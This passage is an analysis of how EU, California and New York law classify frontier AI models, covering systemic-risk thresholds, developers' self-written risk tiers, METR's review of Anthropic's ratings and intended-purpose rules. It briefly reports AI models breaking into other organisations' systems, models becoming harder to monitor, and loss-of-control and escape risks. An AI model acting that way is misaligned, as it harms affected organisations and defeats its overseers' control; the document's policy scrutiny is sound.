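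- results on tests of capability, including autonomy and the tools the model can use;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The last two criteria measure only how much a model is used. The hypothetical assistant from earlier, with 100 million weekly users, would score highly on both if enough of its customers were European businesses. Its scores would be the same whether users wanted help with spreadsheets or with suicidal thoughts.

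*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Commission, argues that reach creates risks of its own. Its main example is bias. A slight political slant might barely affect one user, but it could shift public debate if millions of people consult the same model. This could happen even if the model is not especially capable and nobody misuses it. Röttger and colleagues accept that such risks are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, since reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they consider the risks from reach much more certain, and almost certainly a source of harm already.

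The argument would apply equally to emotional support, which Röttger and colleagues do not discuss. They propose that companies report how many people use each model every month, and they assume that regulators will know nothing about the content of the conversations. They also leave out risks that depend on where people use a model, such as in healthcare. A count of monthly users could put a widely used assistant's model in the systemic-risk class, but it could not detect use drift.

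The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, but one of its recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, would also include a model with a significant market impact "due to its reach". The provider of a popular model well behind the frontier would have a reasonable legal case against designation.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement on August 2, describes the duties for the most advanced models but names no designated model. Designation was not a priority earlier in the year, when the Commission de-prioritised further rules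 on its criteria, according to an internal document reported in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

Models over the compute threshold fall into the systemic-risk class without needing a designation. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models already in the class.

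### How a provider can contest the class

A provider that contests the classification must rely on a specific characteristic of its model. The most direct argument is that the model used a great deal of compute but is less capable than the most advanced models. The stricter duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, so the provider must comply while the Commission considers the case. The duties end if and when the Commission accepts the provider's argument.

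A provider generally cannot rely on safeguards to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission explains that safeguards can make such a risk acceptable but do not remove it, so the provider has to show that the model would pose none even without them. OpenAI similarly assigns its tiers without counting safeguards. A test of the finished system, like xAI's, would be poor evidence because it includes the safeguards.

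If the Commission itself designated a model, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

### What the class requires

Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose a systemic risk. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

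Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from theft and attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. If a company runs an assistant on its own model, the AI Office also enforces the rules on prohibited practices and transparency, so one regulator enforces the model's obligations and much of the law that applies to the product.

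Article 55 does not explain how to assess a systemic risk or when a risk is low enough. Most of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Companies may sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act by other means. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act, but the Code itself says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the Code when it came out in July 2025, and Meta said that it would not sign.

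### Four compulsory risks and a wider search

Every signatory must assess four risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes them as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
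- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The last definition fits a propaganda campaign more obviously than it fits one user's emotional reliance.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. In making this list, they must use what they have learned from monitoring their models after release, including serious incidents and near misses. They then examine the nature and source of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

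In METR's example of how a company might make this choice, the company asks whether a risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities, how large the effect on society could be and how hard the harm would be to undo. A provider that knew 100,000 people were discussing their depression with its assistant every night would have good reason to put mental health on the first list. It could still remove mental health at the next stage by arguing that a weaker model would pose the same risk.

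Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the Code treated risks from a model's reach as secondary. The drafters had deliberately concentrated on risks specific to the most capable models. The final version has the same structure, with four compulsory risks and a wider group that each company must consider.

### Tiers that the company writes

A company that signs the European Commission's Code must define its own risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they may also take into account how a model tends to behave or how likely harm is. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need.

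If tiers don't suit a risk, a company may use other criteria, unless it is one of the four compulsory risks. This could matter for mental health, where harm may depend more on how a model behaves over months of conversation than on what it can do.

The Code contains no ready-made tiers, but METR offers an example for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to check the identity of customers who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. METR stresses that companies may choose other tiers and that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient.

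The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after testing or somebody gets around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the company must add protections, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again. It may proceed only when it finds the risks acceptable.

CSET sees an advantage in setting the criteria beforehand, because a company then cannot relax them when it wants to release a model. This is only partly true, because a company may revise its framework if it records what it changed and why. The AI Office would see the change, since it receives the full text within five business days. The public might not, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

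The Code's rule on acceptance makes no allowance for less careful competitors, whereas the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic do. A signatory might try to write such an allowance into its own criteria, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what could change that conclusion. The report must also describe how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it. After release, the company must also monitor the model inside its own products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must repeat the full assessment if the model's application or its integration into AI systems changes substantially. OpenAI's framework has no comparable trigger. The Code's assessment could therefore take account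 of gradual changes in how people use a model, but only if those changes affect a systemic risk.

### Serious incidents, including mental harm

The duty to report incidents is much broader than the four compulsory risks. A signatory must send a first report within a number of days that depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
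| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must report the harm if it reasonably suspects that its model led to it, directly or indirectly, even if there is only one victim. It has 10 days to report a user's suicide, and 15 days if the user survives with serious psychological harm.

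The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company plans to do. Later the company must add an analysis of the causes, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. It updates the report at least every four weeks while the case is open, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the case.

The weakness of this deadline is that it starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. A person whose depression slowly worsens may never connect this with a chatbot, let alone write to the company. The Code tries to reduce the problem by requiring signatories to check sources such as police reports, news and social media, and to tell users how to report harm. Companies may also combine similar incidents in one report. If an assistant seriously harmed 100 people a week, as in the earlier example, its provider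 could report the cases it knew about together, which might make the pattern easier to see.

Companies also use incident reports when they look for wider systemic risks. A company that had reported many cases of mental harm would find it hard to leave it off its next list of these risks.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward that total. The model in the worked example would be in the EU's systemic-risk class but outside the California law. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

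SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

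Fifty people is far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the harm must come from a "single incident", so a product that injures 100 people a week, one at a time, would not count, however long this continued. The law's reporting duty is also narrower than the EU's. It covers "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe or an injury caused by loss of control over a model, so a user's breakdown after months of conversation would not normally qualify.

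SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities, and the law expressly allows several tiers. Developers must follow their framework or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. METR wrote its example framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code, so a company can use one set of tiers for both.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had different definitions from California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and amendments have since brought its definitions close to California's.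 Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's designation power. A model below 10^26 operations falls outside both laws, even if it is extremely capable or has hundreds of millions of users.

### Matching the tiers to the legal classes

Developers and regulators agree most closely on weapons and cyberattacks, which appear in OpenAI's tiers, the EU Code and SB 53. OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement partly matches the Code's loss-of-control risk, since METR's description of that risk includes models that improve themselves or build other models. They agree less on manipulation. The Code requires developers to assess it and Google DeepMind has a level for it, but neither OpenAI's framework nor SB 53 covers it.

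The legal classes differ from developers' tiers at both the bottom and the top. A model can be in the EU's systemic-risk class without reaching any of its developer's thresholds, and OpenAI no longer has a tier for such a model. The law has no equivalent of the Critical tier. A developer could also find a dangerous capability in a model with too little compute for the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and the stricter duties might then depend on a Commission decision.

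For models within the class, the law relies on developers' own risk tiers to determine what protection each model needs. The EU Code requires companies to write these tiers and act on them, and California can penalise a large developer for ignoring its own. A tier that began as a voluntary promise can therefore have legal force, although the company still sets the threshold for it.

| Developer's rating | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
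|---|---|---|
| Below every threshold, with less than 10^25 operations | Ordinary general-purpose model, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| Below every threshold, with more than 10^25 operations | Systemic-risk class, with all its duties | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| High at OpenAI, a Critical Capability Level at Google DeepMind, or over one of Anthropic's thresholds | No separate class; the Code requires the safeguards that the company has set for the tier | No separate class; a large developer must follow its own framework |
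| Critical at OpenAI | No higher class; release depends on whether the company finds the risk acceptable | No higher class; the company's own framework applies |
| Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation | One of the four compulsory risks | Not a listed route to catastrophe |
| No tier at OpenAI or Anthropic: steady harm to individual users' mental health | Possible wider risk under public health; serious cases are reportable | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk |

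## Whether self-assessment can be relied on

The EU's and California's laws both rely on risk tiers that developers write and apply themselves, so the protection these laws give people is limited by how well developers rate their own models.

The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. Developers hold the evidence, including evidence about models that nobody outside the company has seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times once it included more of the company's internal models. Applying thresholds also takes expert judgement, and rules written by legislators go out of date, as the EU's compute threshold may be doing.

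These points are sound, but they show only that developers must take part in rating their models, not that they should have the last word. Outside experts can judge the same evidence if a company lets them see it. Companies' own methods also go out of date. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August 2026, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

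One argument against relying on self-assessment is that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that gives its model a high rating may have to delay it, restrict it or pay for stronger safeguards. The same company writes the thresholds, can rewrite them, and decides who sees the evidence. This gives it a motive and an opportunity to rate too low, but doesn't prove that it does. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, although the resulting burden was modest and a high rating also advertises how powerful a model is. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also honestly disclosed an 11-month gap in one of its automated filters that it had not noticed earlier, which shows that a company's reports can omit faults it hasn't found.

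### What the written policies are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped these into four equally weighted dimensions and, within each, gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

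Each policy received between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A bare mention scored 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps scored 50%. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the policies, and two others reviewed every score.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion.

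| Dimension | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it did not already track. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

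These scores rate documents, so a careless company with a detailed policy would score higher than a careful one with a vague policy. The criteria describe what mature industries do, so low scores are unsurprising in a young one. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the researchers scored. The comparison between companies is more informative than the absolute scores, because the last column contains only promises that some developer has already made.

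The vague wording matters most for self-assessment. If a company's policy doesn't define "acceptable" risk, nobody outside the company can show that it accepted too much.

xAI's policy illustrates how a company can move its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, from August 2025, did not. The company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a retreat when a company doesn't explain its revisions. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results.

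### METR's checks on Anthropic's ratings

METR has tested some of Anthropic's ratings, starting with those in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

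The August report raised a more serious problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

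The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it understated how close the company was to a threshold in its own policy and omitted that the company might have crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

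Between August 12 and October 29, METR made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's model improvement had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing, staffing and AI use. They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

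| Calculation | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The factor of two falls inside both ranges for Anthropic's models, so the benchmark data can't show whether the company had reached it. The answer depends on judgement, and also on how someone reads the threshold. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If only AI's share of the increase counted, the main estimate would give

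1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

which is below two. Anthropic's policy counts the whole increase, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for much of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and had not seen the full evidence. Four days later Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build.

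Readers can't properly check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

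Disclosing the evidence could help competitors accelerate, which could increase the risk that METR was there to assess. This is a stronger reason to withhold the evidence from the public and rivals than from a government that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full version.

### How independent the reviewers are

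Anthropic has loosened its control over reviewers since the summer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. On October 15 the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, the November assessment showed that the company could still remove the evidence behind those conclusions.

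Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is still not independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

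METR's November work answers part of this criticism, because METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. It took no payment from the company apart from free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. A review of this kind can find errors, but Gyges is right about authority, because the company can narrow or end the review. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

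### Separate duties inside the company

The EU's Code of Practice adds an internal check. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the eighth commitment requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the board or one of its committees oversees the whole process, the managers who own a risk handle it day to day, other staff support and monitor those managers, and an assurance function, such as internal audit, checks that the process works. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

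Internal audit would be a real change for many developers, since few mentioned it in the policies that SaferAI scored. Auditors make it harder for the team that wants to release a model to approve its own rating. But they work for the same company, so they can't remove a conflict of interest that the whole company shares, such as the risk of losing its lead if it delays a release.

### The Commission's first requests

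Unlike METR, the European Commission's AI Office can compel companies to cooperate. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By mid-October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent its requests for information after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security,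 external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act defines a provider as a company that puts a model or system on the market, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, the AI Office will have little power when developers make many of their most important ratings.

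In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By December 6 it was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

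The AI Office was following up on break-ins that the press had already reported. It would have much less reason to ask questions about a rating that was too low but had not yet led to an incident.

### Whether the EU could verify companies' claims

In November 2026, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including compute figures and evaluation results. They also ask the Commission to follow its requests for information with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

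An obvious reply is that regulators have too few people and too little access. METR's work gives a rough idea of the staff required. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is 27.5 person-weeks. If an assessment of each of the Code's four compulsory risks at five companies took the same effort, the total would be

4 × 5 × 27.5 = 550 person-weeks

or about 12 people working for a year. Doing this twice a year would take about 24. The EU could afford that many salaries. It would be harder to find 24 people who can do the work and whom AI companies are not also trying to hire, and some risks would take more effort than the one METR studied.

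Access is partly a legal problem, and the AI Office is better placed than METR to get it. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. The AI Office can demand access to any model the Act covers. It also doesn't have to publish what it learns, so a company can't withhold evidence from it merely because competitors might read it.

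A developer's claims about compute would be the easiest to verify, since officials could check them against the company's chip use. Verifying evaluation results would take much more work. If a developer reports that its model failed a test, officials would have to make their own serious attempt to get the model to succeed.

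## Intended purpose: how EU law classifies a general assistant

EU law classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, and most of the evidence for a chat assistant's purpose is on the provider's website. Officials therefore need far fewer resources to check its class than to check a developer's test results, which takes specialists, computers and access to the model.

### Purpose and misuse

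The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. Under the definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, that use is determined by the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An advertising slogan can therefore change a product's intended purpose even if the engineers never tested the product for that use. A plan that managers have discussed but left out of these materials does not count.

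Reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose. "Misuse" here means only that the provider did not present the product for that use. The term doesn't imply that a lonely person who confides in a writing assistant has done anything wrong.

A system's intended purpose determines its class. Foreseeable misuse matters mostly after classification, because the provider of a high-risk system must account for it when managing risks. The provider of a system that is not high-risk does not have this duty, however predictable the misuse is. Even if the provider of the invented assistant knows that 100,000 people discuss their depression with it every night, that knowledge alone does not change the assistant's class.

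### Two routes to the high-risk class

The first route is through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Features that only add convenience or efficiency do not count, but a component whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever its provider intended. A chatbot inside a teddy bear might come under this rule if a malfunction could hurt a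 child and the bear required an outside assessment.

A general assistant on a website is not part of any such product. This route could apply to it only if it were a medical device, which depends on whether it has a medical purpose.

The second route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses listed are high-risk. The employment uses, for example, include software that ranks job applicants but not software that books interview rooms. Modulos, a company that sells AI-governance software, quotes the Commission as calling Annex III "an exhaustive list". The list does not include emotional support, therapy or companionship.

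Even a listed use may be exempt. Under Article 6(3), a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
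- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

*The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists classifying documents and reorganising information among the Commission's examples of exempt tasks. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate their traits or behaviour automatically.

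This exemption is of little use to providers of general assistants. An assistant that can sort job applications by date can also rank the applicants, so its provider could hardly argue that it only does the sorting. The profiling rule does not help users who seek emotional support. An assistant that remembers someone's moods for months may well be profiling that person, but the rule only removes an exemption from uses already on the list.

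### When the rules apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The 2026 amendments delayed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published the quality management standard in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

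Systems released before the relevant date get further relief. The high-risk rules apply to them only once their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This test is easier to apply to a machine sold in one fixed form than to a chat assistant, which its provider changes often. Replacing the assistant's underlying model would probably count as a significant design change. A change in what users talk about would not, so it could not end the relief.

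### When a provider claims that its product can do anything

Companies rarely advertise their general assistants for ranking job applicants. They are more likely to promise help with almost anything, so it is unclear whether recruitment is part of the intended purpose. The European Commission addressed this problem in paragraph 12 of its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification.

Under paragraph 12, the starting point is all the material in which a provider describes its product, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If this material presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its application or excluding high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the system to be intended for high-risk uses as well, which makes it high-risk. This applies particularly when the system can perform those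 uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

A provider cannot avoid this result merely by excluding a use in its terms of service. The exclusion fails if the provider's examples, positioning or overall presentation effectively promote that use. The provider must describe any limits clearly and concretely in all its materials.

Without such a rule, a company could earn money from employers who screen applicants with its assistant, and avoid the high-risk duties by never mentioning recruitment. Under paragraph 12, the company must either accept the high-risk classification or tell its customers plainly what the product is not for.

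But the rule also weakens the distinction between purpose and misuse. Paragraph 12 treats recruitment as an intended use if it is foreseeable and the provider has not excluded it. If the provider properly excludes it, the same use by the same employers becomes misuse, even though the product may be identical.

A provider could also challenge the rule in court. The Act's definition of intended purpose does not mention contracts, terms of service or usage policies, and guidelines cannot widen a legal definition. The Commission could answer that contracts, terms and policies are all "statements" by the provider, which the definition does include. That reading seems reasonable, but it is harder to explain how a provider's silence could count as a statement.

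Another objection is that the rule covers too much. Most general assistants can rank applicants or mark exams, so many could become high-risk in December 2027, although the draft describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate. Modulos thinks the draft implies wider duties for companies in several of the listed areas than Annex III seemed to at first. However, providers can avoid this fairly easily by rewriting their materials. Many may therefore carefully exclude high-risk uses, and the rule may add few high-risk systems.

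Paragraph 12 may not remain in the final guidelines. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft from June 23 to July 23 and promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software company Secure Privacy. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the guidelines by early December. It had already missed the Act's February 2, 2026 deadline for guidance on Article 6.

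The guidelines will not be binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes the draft as a strong indication of how the Commission will approach classification and notes that national authorities are expected to follow it.

### Three versions of the invented assistant

Suppose the provider of the invented assistant is choosing between three ways of presenting it, with the same model, interface and users in each case.

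| Version | Website and sales material | Terms of service | Class under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Help with anything, at work or at home" | No mention of high-risk uses | High-risk |
| Contradictory | The same slogan, with a story about a company that halved its pile of job applications | One sentence forbidding every use in Annex III | High-risk |
| Limited | A writing and coding assistant, with a clear list of the high-risk uses it is not for | The same list | Not high-risk |

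The open-ended version is high-risk because the assistant can rank job applicants, the provider could foresee that employers would use it for this, and the materials don't exclude that use. In the contradictory version, the terms exclude recruitment but the customer story promotes it.

If the provider deleted that story and kept the rest, the answer would be less clear. A promise of help with anything at work arguably includes recruitment, but it is much weaker evidence of promotion than a success story about job applications. The draft gives no test for how vague a slogan must be before an exclusion in the terms can outweigh it.

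The classification does not depend on how many people confide in the assistant. If the number rose from 100,000 to ten million, the open-ended and contradictory versions would still be high-risk because of job applications, and the limited version would still not be. If the provider advertised the limited version as someone to talk to at night, its intended purpose would change, but the new purpose is not in Annex III, and paragraph 12 cannot add a use to that list. The limited version would become high-risk only if the advertising gave it a medical purpose and it needed an outside assessment as a medical device.

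The rule could also, oddly, make a provider's duty to consider users with depression depend on whether its assistant can rank job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks to health from both its intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The provider of the open-ended version would therefore have to consider these users. The provider of the limited version would not have this duty, even though the same people use its product for the same conversations.

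### When a customer becomes the provider

By excluding high-risk uses properly, a provider can also shift responsibility to its customers. Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

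The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but someone at a company does so anyway. Under EU law, that company may have changed Copilot's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, warns that these provisions could be a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

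Whether this happens would depend partly on paragraph 12. The open-ended version of the invented assistant is already high-risk, so the developer keeps the provider's duties when an employer uses it to rank applicants. An employer that uses the limited version for the same task makes it high-risk and becomes the provider.

It seems fair to hold the employer responsible for a use that it chose and the developer had forbidden. But the employer did not train the model and may know little about how it works. The 2026 amendments therefore require the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the new provider, here the employer, access for testing. A refusal can lead to a fine. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider of the limited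 version has specified this, so the employer could have all the duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

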